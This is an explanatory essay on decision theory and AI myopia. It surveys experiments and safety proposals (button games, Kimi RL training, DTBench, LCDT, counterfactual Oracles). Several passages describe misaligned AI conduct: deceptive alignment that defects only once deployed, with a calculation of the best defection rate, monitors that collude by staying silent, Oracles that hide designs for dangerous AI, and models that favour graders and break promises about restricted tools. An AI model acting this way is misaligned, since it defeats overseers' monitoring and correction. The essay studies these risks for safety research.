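An agent that cares only about its own reward can also refrain from pressing because it doesn't know which step it is at. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes the button game so that pressing still gives the agent 1 but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, instead of from the next agent. If an agent assigns probability s to being past step 1,000, its expected reward from pressing is 1 − 10s, so it refrains when s is above 10%. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be at any step will refrain if the series has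 more than 1,111 steps.

Here too, the agent's choice can depend on its rule for self-locating belief. Suppose a series lasts at least 1,000 steps and has a 15% chance of lasting 2,000. A thirder has a credence of about 13% that it is past step 1,000 and refrains from pressing, while a halfer has a credence of 7.5% and presses. *Open Problems with Myopia* applies the idea to an AI system that doesn't know whether it is in training or deployment. The system might behave deceptively because it expects to gain more than it would lose.

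In the prisoner's dilemma where the players' actions may be swapped, a selfish player does better to cooperate, whatever the other player tries to do, if the chance of a swap, t, is above one third. Against a player who tries to cooperate, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2 − 3t. Against a player who tries to defect, cooperating is worth 3t − 1 and defecting is worth −1. If a player learns that there will be no swap, defecting is at least as good for her whatever the other player does, so CDT gives her no reason to cooperate.

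## What do training and tests on AI models show?

Training can make an agent defer or stop without giving it any view about decision theory. In the STOP and DEFERENCE game, an agent either takes 1 and ends the game, or loses 1 so that its predecessor gains 10. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that led to high reward, so the result depends on which rewards the algorithm credits to which choice. If it credits each choice only with the reward from the same episode, STOP gets 1 and DEFERENCE gets −1. Training then reinforces STOP, however much the agents would gain if they all deferred.

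Suppose instead that the algorithm also credits a choice with the payment that comes back from the next episode. Training then reinforces DEFERENCE once the current policy defers with probability above 0.2, the same threshold that applied to a CDT agent's confidence that its successor would defer. The learner needs no expectations about its successor, but the outcome depends on its initial policy. A policy that starts by deferring 10% of the time will drift towards always stopping, while one that starts at 30% will drift towards always deferring. If the algorithm also credits a choice with every later agent's reward, the threshold falls to 0.1. These results are calculated from the game's payoffs, not taken from an experiment.

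The button game has no such threshold. When the algorithm counts the next agent's loss, pressing earns 9 less than refraining no matter what the next agent does, so training reinforces refraining from the start.

A 2020 experiment showed that crediting each choice only with the reward from its own episode can fail to make an agent myopic.

### Selection between whole policies

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of whether a supposedly myopic learner is actually myopic. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1.

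| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

The learning algorithm credits each move only with its immediate reward, so every move is in effect a separate episode. On any single move, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But a policy that cooperates with probability p averages (p − 1)/2 per move, which is 0 if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects.

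Ordinary learners almost always learned to defect, as Krueger and colleagues intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often learned to cooperate, even though each learner's algorithm still ignored all later rewards.

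Cooperation arises partly because selection can compare learners over more than a single move. But it also appeared when selection took place after every move and was based only on the latest reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it collects the benefit of its earlier cooperation. An EDT agent in the button game refrains for the same reason, but these learners don't have to think about their predecessors, because selection copies whichever learners are better off.

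An example with five learners shows why defectors have trouble spreading. At first, all five cooperate and earn 0. Then one defects and earns 1/2, so selection copies it onto another learner. On the next move, the new defector earns 1/2, but the original defector is now playing against its own earlier defection and earns −1/2. That is the lowest score of the five, so selection overwrites the original defector.

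Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without any selection, but only with special starting conditions. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated when it had just cooperated, which made cooperating look better than it was. They gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its starting state as if it had just cooperated. It then ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but it always learned to defect without this kind of start.

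A technique called context swapping moves learners between copies of the environment to stop the cooperation that selection produced. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner takes its place, which may be a competitor. With swapping, cooperation fell nearly to the level of ordinary learning, although with ten learners and selection after every move, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests shift faster, and context swapping did little to prevent this.

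The experiment shows that a myopic learning rule doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour when something else selects between the learners. It can't show how often large models learn to make sacrifices across episodes, because the agents in the main test were tiny, and each one's policy was a single probability.

### Environments that respond to the policy

In Krueger's test, an agent's move directly changes its next reward. Omega's prize instead depends on the agent's policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learning under this kind of dependence in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In their example, a self-driving car alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving in a trial, and careful driving works better. If the company then makes all its cars drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and careful driving works less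 well than it did in the trial.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, if the predictor expects one-boxing, taking one box earns 10 and taking both earns 15. If it expects two-boxing, the rewards are 0 and 5. The predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability that the agent's policy assigns to it, so always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. Yet under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so a learner that keeps trying both options moves towards the worse policy.

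Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does, can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it keeps exploring, forms accurate estimates and increasingly chooses the action that looks best. A policy is ratifiable if an agent following it has no reason to deviate. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring could get stuck on one-boxing, because it would no longer find out what two-boxing earns.

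Some learning algorithms never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities at random with equal probability. An algorithm that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks better can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching from one city to the other.

We can apply the theorem to Nesov's problem by having Omega award the prize with the same probability that the agent's policy gives to paying. After tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, whatever the agent's policy is, so refusing is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that initially paid reliably would average $4,950 per toss, but further training would teach it to refuse, and it would then earn nothing.

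Crediting later rewards to earlier choices wouldn't fix this, although it can fix the DEFERENCE game. Deferring keeps that game going, which makes a later reward possible. But paying Omega on one toss doesn't change what Omega would award on the next, because Omega bases its prediction on the agent's policy, not its record. The algorithm would therefore add the same expected prize to paying and to refusing. If Omega instead based its prediction on what the agent had done on earlier tosses, paying would cause later prizes, and crediting those prizes to the earlier payments would reinforce paying.

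Selection between policies could favour paying, but only if it is based on enough tosses. Suppose half of a large population pays and half refuses, and population-based training copies the best fifth of learners over the worst fifth after a single toss. About a quarter of the learners are payers who won $10,000, and another quarter are payers who lost $100. The best and worst fifths are therefore both made up of payers, and the share of payers doesn't change. If training selects after ten tosses instead, only about one payer in a thousand will never have won. The worst fifth will then consist almost entirely of refusers, and paying will spread.

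Bell's theorem also doesn't cover every possible learner. For example, the infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. Rewards can be scores assigned by a person or another program, rather than payoffs from the environment. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it, where the overseer scores each action by calculating its expected value. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses in the calculation. An overseer who favoured the policy of paying Omega could reward the agent for handing over $100, and even a learner that maximised only its next score would learn to pay.

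### Training a language model against copies of itself

Developers often train language models with algorithms that adjust the policy directly, without first estimating the value of each action. Bell and colleagues leave such algorithms to later work. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment that used one on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. Kimi played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against another instance with the same weights and prompt. In the basic game, each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2, so both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect.

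In one of the 32 prompts, two stalls at a fair each decide whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, both instances write a haiku, and the score depends on whether each mentions a river. None of the prompts used terms such as "prisoner", "twin" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

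This method rewards defection even though defection makes everyone worse off. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperating answer scores 0.8 and a defecting answer scores 1.8, so training reinforces defection. In the basic game, the average payoff equals the rate of cooperation, so it falls towards zero as defection spreads. Scoring each answer by the total payoff of both players would reward cooperation instead, because cooperating adds 1 to that total.

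The games weren't all this clear-cut. In some, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10 instead of 2. If both instances cooperate with probability p and choose independently, each can expect

p² + 9p(1 − p),

which is highest when p is about 0.56. At that point each player averages about 2.5, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. Some defection is therefore good for both players in these games, and the best shared policy is to randomise. Training that ends in constant defection still goes too far.

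At the start of training, Kimi held its price at the fair because its copy would reach the same conclusion. By the end of training, 70 steps later, it still noted that the other vendor was identical, but it cut its price sharply because that was better whatever the other vendor did. When asked for its overall favourite decision theory in 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before. It also said that cooperating with a twin was irrational in 18 answers out of 20, which it had never said before training.

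That opinion depended on how the question was worded. When asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi never said yes in 20 answers, before or after training. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with LessWrong that cooperation was rational.

An EDT agent can also defect against a copy of itself, so defection alone doesn't show that a model follows CDT. Suppose an EDT agent doesn't know how often it cooperates and thinks every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. It should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. It gives up 1 by cooperating and gains an expected 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67, so it defects. Kimi's shift towards CDT is clearer in its reasoning and its answers to general questions than in its choices.

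The experimenters designed these games to produce the effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models in games that closely mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents might push only weakly towards CDT, and other training might easily reverse the effect. The study tested only one model and rewarded defection, so it provides little evidence about what rewarding cooperation would do. One reader suggested having several models each play against copies of themselves, with the most successful models becoming more common. Selection between models would then favour cooperation, much as population-based training did in Krueger's test.

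### What DTBench can and can't detect

The experimenters also tested Kimi on DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. A team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created it, and Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, DTBench has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 attitude questions without them. A capability question can ask what a given theory recommends, while an attitude question asks what the model itself favours. Guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right.

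After training, 24 of Kimi's attitude answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 8 were about problems with several parties, 7 about problems with a predictor, 3 about stag hunts (games in which each player does well by cooperating only if the others do too) and 3 about abstract questions. The change spread well beyond the situations in the training prompts. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so the change wasn't just a loss of ability to apply the theories.

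More capable models have tended to move in the opposite direction from Kimi. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic, in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, reports that more capable models tend to favour EDT more. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same trend in 2025. Better reasoners may see more merit in the arguments against CDT, or newer models may have been trained on more writing by people who reject it. A correlation across models can't distinguish between these explanations, and developers change many things at once between one model and the next.

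The trend is a little puzzling because the Kimi result suggests that training with other agents should push models towards CDT. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, someone who helped develop DTBench took the trend as evidence that AI companies don't yet do much training of this kind. Companies may also reward groups of agents for their joint success, which would favour cooperation.

DTBench's main limitation for studying counterfactual mugging is that it compares only EDT with CDT. One of its developers said the team chose this as the initial scope and would like to add updatelessness. EDT and the updateless theories agree on most of the questions, so a model can score as strongly opposed to CDT and still refuse to pay Omega, as an EDT agent would. Transparent Newcomb or Parfit's hitchhiker would better distinguish EDT from the updateless theories, and one reader asked why the experimenters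 hadn't used the hitchhiker.

### Telling a model how similar its partner is

A model may cooperate with a copy but have no clear choice when its partner is only somewhat like it. Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They varied the stated similarity from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and sampled ten answers at each level. At this stage, the percentages were assigned in the prompt rather than measured.

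When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity level, six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several levels.

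The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection, cooperating only slightly more as similarity rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the stated similarity was 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. With only ten answers per level, chance could have affected the results considerably, but it probably doesn't explain a fall from seven cooperative answers to none. GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small models, so larger models from the same companies may behave differently.

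A similarity score doesn't specify what a model's partner will do when the two differ. In the basic version of the Kimi experiment, each player can give up 1 for the other to gain 2. Suppose the partner matches the agent's choice with probability X. If it otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2X − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when X is above 50%. If it otherwise does the opposite of what the agent does, defecting is worth 2 − 2X, so cooperating is better only when X is above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found that most models that made such calculations assumed the partner would otherwise defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite.

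They also propose a kind of equilibrium based on similarity. An agent considering a new strategy assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. A shared strategy is stable if, under this assumption, no switch would benefit the agent. At b = 0 this is the Nash equilibrium of ordinary game theory, and at b = 1 only the best shared strategy is stable. With the payoffs above, always defecting is stable when b is at most 1/2, and always cooperating is stable when b is at least 1/2.

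The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperate out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to check this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Appeals to the model's own payoff were common in every setting, and superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. This fits the argument that a selfish agent can have a reason to cooperate with similar agents, though what a model writes before answering may not determine its answer.

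Other results make it less likely that the models were carefully estimating a correlation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In later tests, Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when told how different the players were instead of how similar. Cooperation also became much harder to achieve with more than two players.

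Kundu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who told agents whether their partner would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether agents expected the partner to reason as they did, rather than on whether it was the same model. This is the kind of similarity that matters in the button game. In another 2026 study, Meulemans and colleagues had agents infer how similar they were to each other from their past interactions. This is closer to a real series of episodes, where no one gives the agent a reliable similarity percentage.

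### Stated theories and actual choices

The Kimi study's experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite decision theory, and each chose FDT in all 100 samples. FDT recommends paying Omega, but a model that names FDT may not pay. One reader argued that a model can imitate supporters of many theories and may be telling users what they seem to want to hear, since FDT is obscure and people who bring it up often like it.

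Training may also teach models to look for what a grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of a training run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward a certain style of code and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how much the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

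Later versions of the model sided with the grader more. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. That belief affected an early version much less. Højmark and colleagues also cite related findings from Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward, which can affect its behavior.

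None of this tests whether a model would give something up for another instance, but it shows why a model's answers on a benchmark may be a poor guide to its behaviour. A model that sides with its grader might endorse FDT in a philosophical discussion because it expects approval, and still press the button when pressing earns reward. Kundu's experiments come closer to testing behaviour because the models had to choose moves, but the payoffs were only numbers in a prompt. In the Kimi training, by contrast, the payoffs determined which answers the algorithm reinforced.

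None of these experiments offers a current language model Omega's bargain or lets it give up reward to benefit a later episode. In the games that Kimi and Kundu's models played, partners choose at the same time and can't see each other's moves, so EDT and FDT can both recommend cooperation. A model that cooperates in those games might still refuse to pay Omega once it has seen the coin land tails.

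An experimenter could test this directly and fairly easily by telling a model that the coin landed tails, asking it for the payment, and using its answer as the prediction for a separate run in which the coin landed heads. The experimenter could also ask the model before the toss, to check whether seeing tails changes its choice. An EDT agent would agree to pay before the toss but refuse after seeing tails, while an updateless agent would pay in both cases.

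However, a model tested this way might suspect that its run supplies the prediction. If it cared about the reward in the other run, it might then pay for purely causal reasons, so paying would not show that it was updateless. To test for updatelessness, the experimenter would need to predict the model's choice without running it on the same request, for example from its answers to other questions, and the model would have to believe that the prediction was made this way.

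## Can an agent be built that refuses such payments?

Some AI safety researchers would welcome a model that refuses such payments. They worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system with its own goals behaves well during training so that training won't change those goals, then acts on them after deployment. Researchers hoped that a myopic system would have no reason to do this, because it never gives up immediate reward for something later.

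*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a milder example, in which trainers reward an AI for imitating a person. A far-sighted imitator might give people a very simple plan, even if a human wouldn't, because it would then be easy to imitate someone carrying out the plan. A myopic imitator has no reason to do this, since it ignores later rewards.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* applies the same hope to recent systems that mainly want to do well in training and evaluation. An instance that wants only the reward for its current episode would willingly report another instance, so developers could use one to monitor the other. But if a similar instance also monitors the monitor's own work, an EDT or FDT agent may reason that if it reports the other instance, its own monitor will report it too. It may therefore stay silent, just as an agent in the button game may hold back.

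Myopia alone wouldn't guarantee safety. An agent could myopically pursue the goal of never pressing the button, and any sequence of actions is ideal for some myopic goal. *Open Problems with Myopia* says training is unlikely to produce the more perverse of these goals, and instead looks for a way to stop myopic agents from reasoning about other instances.

### A deliberately dumb decision theory

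The post suggests a "dumb decision theory", or DDT. A DDT agent defects against copies of itself and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It cheats on deals with other instances, never doubts which instance it is, and refuses counterfactual muggings. It also never turns itself into an agent that does otherwise, or builds one. The name is a little unfair, since a DDT agent might think that agents that pay Omega are wasting money.

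CDT already meets the requirements on copies and counterfactual muggings. A CDT agent also shows every low card in Alice's card game. This loses it money, but an overseer may like having an AI that can't keep secrets from anyone who understands how it thinks.

These deals are acausal trades, in which agents that can't affect each other each do their part because they predict that the other will. A CDT agent takes whatever benefit the other provides but doesn't do its own part. *Open Problems with Myopia* also proposes that the agent pretend it will keep the bargain. This is odd for a design meant to prevent deception, although the agent is meant to deceive other agents and not the developers.

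An agent that uses CDT may still doubt which instance it is, and if it does, it may pay, as in the case of Omega's possible copy. One idea is to have the agent plan using only its most probable model of the world, so that it ignores a 13% chance of being past step 1,000 in the longer button game. A reader of the post objected that this wouldn't work if the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation. The agent would have to believe, roughly, that it is on a planet where life arose naturally and that no other intelligence arranged for its creators to exist. Being sure who it is wouldn't be enough, because it could be sure that it is a simulation. The reader doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

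CDT clearly fails to stay as it is, because a CDT agent gains by rewriting itself to pay predictors that haven't yet examined it. Myopia weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. In the button game, a myopic CDT agent gains nothing by changing itself or its successor, because the loss it wants to avoid comes from its predecessor. But in the STOP and DEFERENCE game, an agent that can make sure its successor will defer gets 9 by continuing and only 1 by stopping, so it would build the kind of agent the developers wanted to avoid.

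### Treating other agents as beyond influence

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose a change to CDT that would remove this incentive. An LCDT ("lonely" CDT) agent starts with an ordinary causal graph. Before choosing, it finds every path from its act to another agent's decision and cuts the last arrow. It then predicts the other agent's decision from its prior belief about what it will do itself, and keeps that prediction fixed whichever act it considers. It treats its own future decisions as other agents' decisions, so it sees no point in rewriting itself or its successor. Shimi and Hubinger expect it to do nothing instead, because that takes the least effort.

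They test the theory on a small model of deception. In its simplest version, the agent faces one training step and then one deployment step, and can't tell them apart. In training, defecting earns 1 and ends the run, while cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent on. In deployment, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns nothing. An agent that defects with probability d at each step can expect

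d + 4d(1 − d),

which is highest at d = 5/8, where it comes to about 1.56. Always defecting earns only 1. (The post quotes 1/3 as the usual answer, but that figure belongs to the absent-minded driver, a similar puzzle with different payoffs.) An agent that plans ahead therefore sometimes behaves well in training in order to misbehave in deployment.

The LCDT agent always defects. It treats its actions in training as having no effect on the overseer, so it is indifferent there, and it calculates that defecting is better in deployment. Shimi and Hubinger want the agent to misbehave at the first step, where its developers can catch it.

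LCDT could also block the causal argument for paying an Omega that runs copies of the agent. An agent with credence q in being the copy would normally count the $10,000 that its payment causes Omega to award. But Omega decides whether to make the award, so an LCDT agent removes the causal link from its payment to that decision and values paying at −$100(1 − q). This works only if the agent's causal graph labels Omega as an agent. One reader imagined an adversary that uses a program too simple to count as an agent to run 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and reward a particular action. There is then no agent's decision between the action and the reward, so LCDT removes no link and the agent may do what the adversary wants.

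An LCDT agent can still pursue long-term goals. If it wants paperclips, it might start building a factory today because, under its prior, it will probably continue tomorrow. In the button game, if it cared about rewards in later episodes, it would not press the button, because pressing harms the next agent without depending on another agent's decision. To press reliably, it needs a myopic goal as well.

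The agent can form very strange beliefs about its successors, and whether it refuses the payment depends on how someone drew its graph. Suppose it thinks its successor in the STOP and DEFERENCE game would defer with probability q. If it holds that prediction fixed, it may expect the payment even after pressing STOP, which leaves no successor to make it. It then values STOP at 1 + 10q and DEFERENCE at −1 + 10q, so it stops whatever q is. If its graph also has an arrow running directly from the end of the environment to the missing payment, it values STOP at only 1 and defers when q is above 0.2, as a CDT agent would.

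Readers made the same complaint using the example of a man flying a kite. If an LCDT agent burns the kite, it must still think he is as likely to be flying it as before. Hubinger accepted this, but replied that the agent can learn with an accurate model of the world and uses the distorted one only when it chooses. He also said that the aim was an agent that never deceives, which is a more modest goal than an agent with good values. If an LCDT agent would delete itself to free up disk space because it assumes its future self will carry on regardless, it will also do so in training, where its developers can correct it.

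This is a fair defence of LCDT as a way to expose bad behaviour, but the developers still have to correct a great deal. The agent will accept any harm caused through other agents' decisions if it gains even slightly in some other way. It also has to recognise other agents as agents. If it models a person as a physical mechanism, it can look for inputs that make the person do what it wants, and LCDT no longer prevents deception.

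LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. Shimi and Hubinger admit that an LCDT agent can't ask a human to open a door, because it doesn't think asking will make any difference. If its reward comes from a person's approval, it is indifferent between all its answers. Shimi and Hubinger would instead use it as a simulator that predicts what someone would say and gives the same answer, which requires no influence over anyone. They would prefer it to simulate HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers a question by consulting simulated copies of herself, who can consult further copies. A reader pointed out that such a simulation presumably contains agents, so the LCDT agent would misjudge the effects of its adjustments to the simulation. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern.

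### Stopping Oracles from cooperating

Stuart Armstrong came to the problem through work on Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Most Oracles would have a motive to manipulate the people who read their answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes a "counterfactual Oracle" meant to lack this motive. A random event occasionally erases its answer before anyone reads it, and the Oracle receives a score only when this happens.

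Armstrong later noticed that two such Oracles could help each other. Each hides in its answer a design for a dangerous AI that will give the other Oracle the highest possible score, as long as the other has done the same. Suppose each answer has an independent probability ε of erasure. When one Oracle's answer is erased, the other's still reaches a reader with probability 1 − ε. If the scheme gains an Oracle b in that case and costs it a when both answers are erased, cooperation is better for both whenever

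b(1 − ε) > aε.

With ε at 1%, b needs to be only slightly more than a hundredth of a.

Two CDT Oracles won't make this bargain, but a CDT Oracle isn't safe if the other Oracle follows FDT. The FDT Oracle can decide to send the dangerous design whatever happens. The CDT Oracle works this out from the other's code and sees that sending a dangerous design too is its best reply on purely causal grounds, so it does what the bargain would require without ever agreeing to it.

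Armstrong's remedy mixes the two theories. The agent first supposes that it and everything that copies or predicts it will give some harmless default answer, and works out how other agents would respond. It then treats those responses as fixed and picks its own best answer. An Oracle that expects only a harmless answer from its partner has no reason to send a dangerous design, so both give honest answers. In the button game, such an agent presses the button no matter which default its designers choose, because the default only determines what it assumes about its predecessor.

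The remedy has the same two weak points as CDT. First, an agent that doesn't know which Oracle it is may start choosing for all its copies, so the designers have to tell it where it is and make it act on that even if they are wrong. A distant simulator could give a simulated Oracle the same instruction. Second, the agent would prefer to build a successor of a different kind. Another agent can also pretend to be immovable, and Armstrong's agent has to recognise the bluff.

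*Acausal trade barriers*, an earlier proposal of Armstrong's, changes what the agent values and leaves its decision theory alone. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each can make one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants, and they reason identically, so both cooperate and each gets ten. Now let X be the almost certain event that someone switches Clippy on, and replace Clippy's utility p with

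p′ = p − E(p | not X).

If both cooperate, Stapley makes ten paperclips and would have made them even if Clippy had never run, so p′ is about 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not exist if Clippy had never run, so p′ is 1 − 0 = 1. If Stapley's utility is changed in the same way, both defect.

A partner that can check whether Clippy exists offers a way around the barrier. If Stapley would make paperclips only for a Clippy that had been switched on, there is nothing to subtract and cooperation is worth 10 again. Omega is in effect such a partner, because it presumably awards nothing to an agent that never ran. An updateless agent with the altered utility would therefore still value the policy of paying at $4,950.

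### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

All these designs specify how an agent reasons, but developers mostly control how they train it. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards each episode separately, from myopic cognition, in which the system itself cares only about the present episode. Myopic training may not produce myopic cognition, for several reasons. One, shown in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, is that selection between learners can undo the effect of the training.

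The trainers themselves can look ahead. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA, a method that optimises each action myopically for a human's judgement of whether it is generally good. An overseer who knew that pressing the button would take 10 from the next agent might withhold approval. The agent would then refrain for the sake of its own immediate reward, and nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it also cared about its successor.

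Myopic training could also reward far-sighted goals by accident. Suppose trainers reward an AI each day for collecting stamps, but the AI wants only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up other stamps and scores badly. If it also cares about blue stamps next year, it may collect every colour today so that training doesn't change its goal. The far-sighted version scores higher, so training based only on each day's score could favour it. Training could instead make the AI want stamps of every colour, and it isn't clear which change is easier.

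In the discussion of *Open Problems with Myopia*, one contributor thought that encouraging myopia by rewarding behaviour would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. The contributor preferred that an overseer inspect how the system reasons, but this requires knowing what myopic reasoning looks like inside the system.

Another reader thought instilling a dumb decision theory would be about as hard as instilling good values. The reader compared the plan to holding a crocodile's mouth shut, which works because the muscles that open its jaws are much weaker than those that close them. If the two tasks are equally hard, developers might as well aim for good values, which would make the restraint unnecessary. However, the reader was guessing about the difficulty, and defecting against a copy is at least easier to define and score than having good values.

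According to a later comment, which is the most hopeful reply, the usual reinforcement learning methods already push reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, counterfactual muggings and Parfit's hitchhiker, provided that developers train them in similar enough environments with other agents. Kimi's move towards CDT supports this for prisoner's dilemmas, although producing that move required games designed for the purpose.

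The same commenter was less hopeful about the rest of the list. Training may do little to remove an agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation, because an agent trying to please a simulator will usually also do whatever earns reward in training. The commenter also thought it hard to guarantee that an agent wouldn't turn itself into something else, since long-term values seem likely to dominate when a system reasons for long enough. Redwood Research describes how this could happen during deployment. One instance might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and then pass the goal to other instances through shared memory. This might need to happen only once, so even a model that was reliably myopic at the end of training might not stay myopic.

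### The case for wanting updateless AI

Restraint in the button game looks bad only because it represents deception. The same payoffs could describe an AI that puts a little effort into writing clear notes and saves the instance that takes over its work ten times as much effort, which most people would want an AI to do. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes an agent as already coordinated with itself at other times and in other possible situations, with each instance carrying out its part of a shared policy. Updateless reasoning makes the best use of this coordination, and an agent that treated its other instances as strangers would lose much of it.

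Refusal has other drawbacks for the people an AI works for. A CDT agent that turns Omega down will also pay a blackmailer who has predicted that it would. An agent that breaks every deal it can is also hard for developers to make deals with. Redwood Research suggests giving AIs that are easy to satisfy most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. This can work with an agent that never keeps its word, but only while the developers can check what it is doing and withhold what it wants.

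The potential gains are larger if systems with different goals cooperate. Oesterheld argues that superrational agents in distant parts of a large universe should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, because this captures the full gains from trade. An AI that accepted this argument would give some weight to the goals of agents it will never meet.

Such an agent wouldn't necessarily give any weight to our interests. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, So8res warns against assuming that agents with these decision theories are friendly, and mentions the suggestion that an AI bent on making paperclips might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Restraint in the button game depends on the agents reasoning alike. People who reason quite differently from an AI and can't predict what it will do may have nothing comparable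 to offer it.
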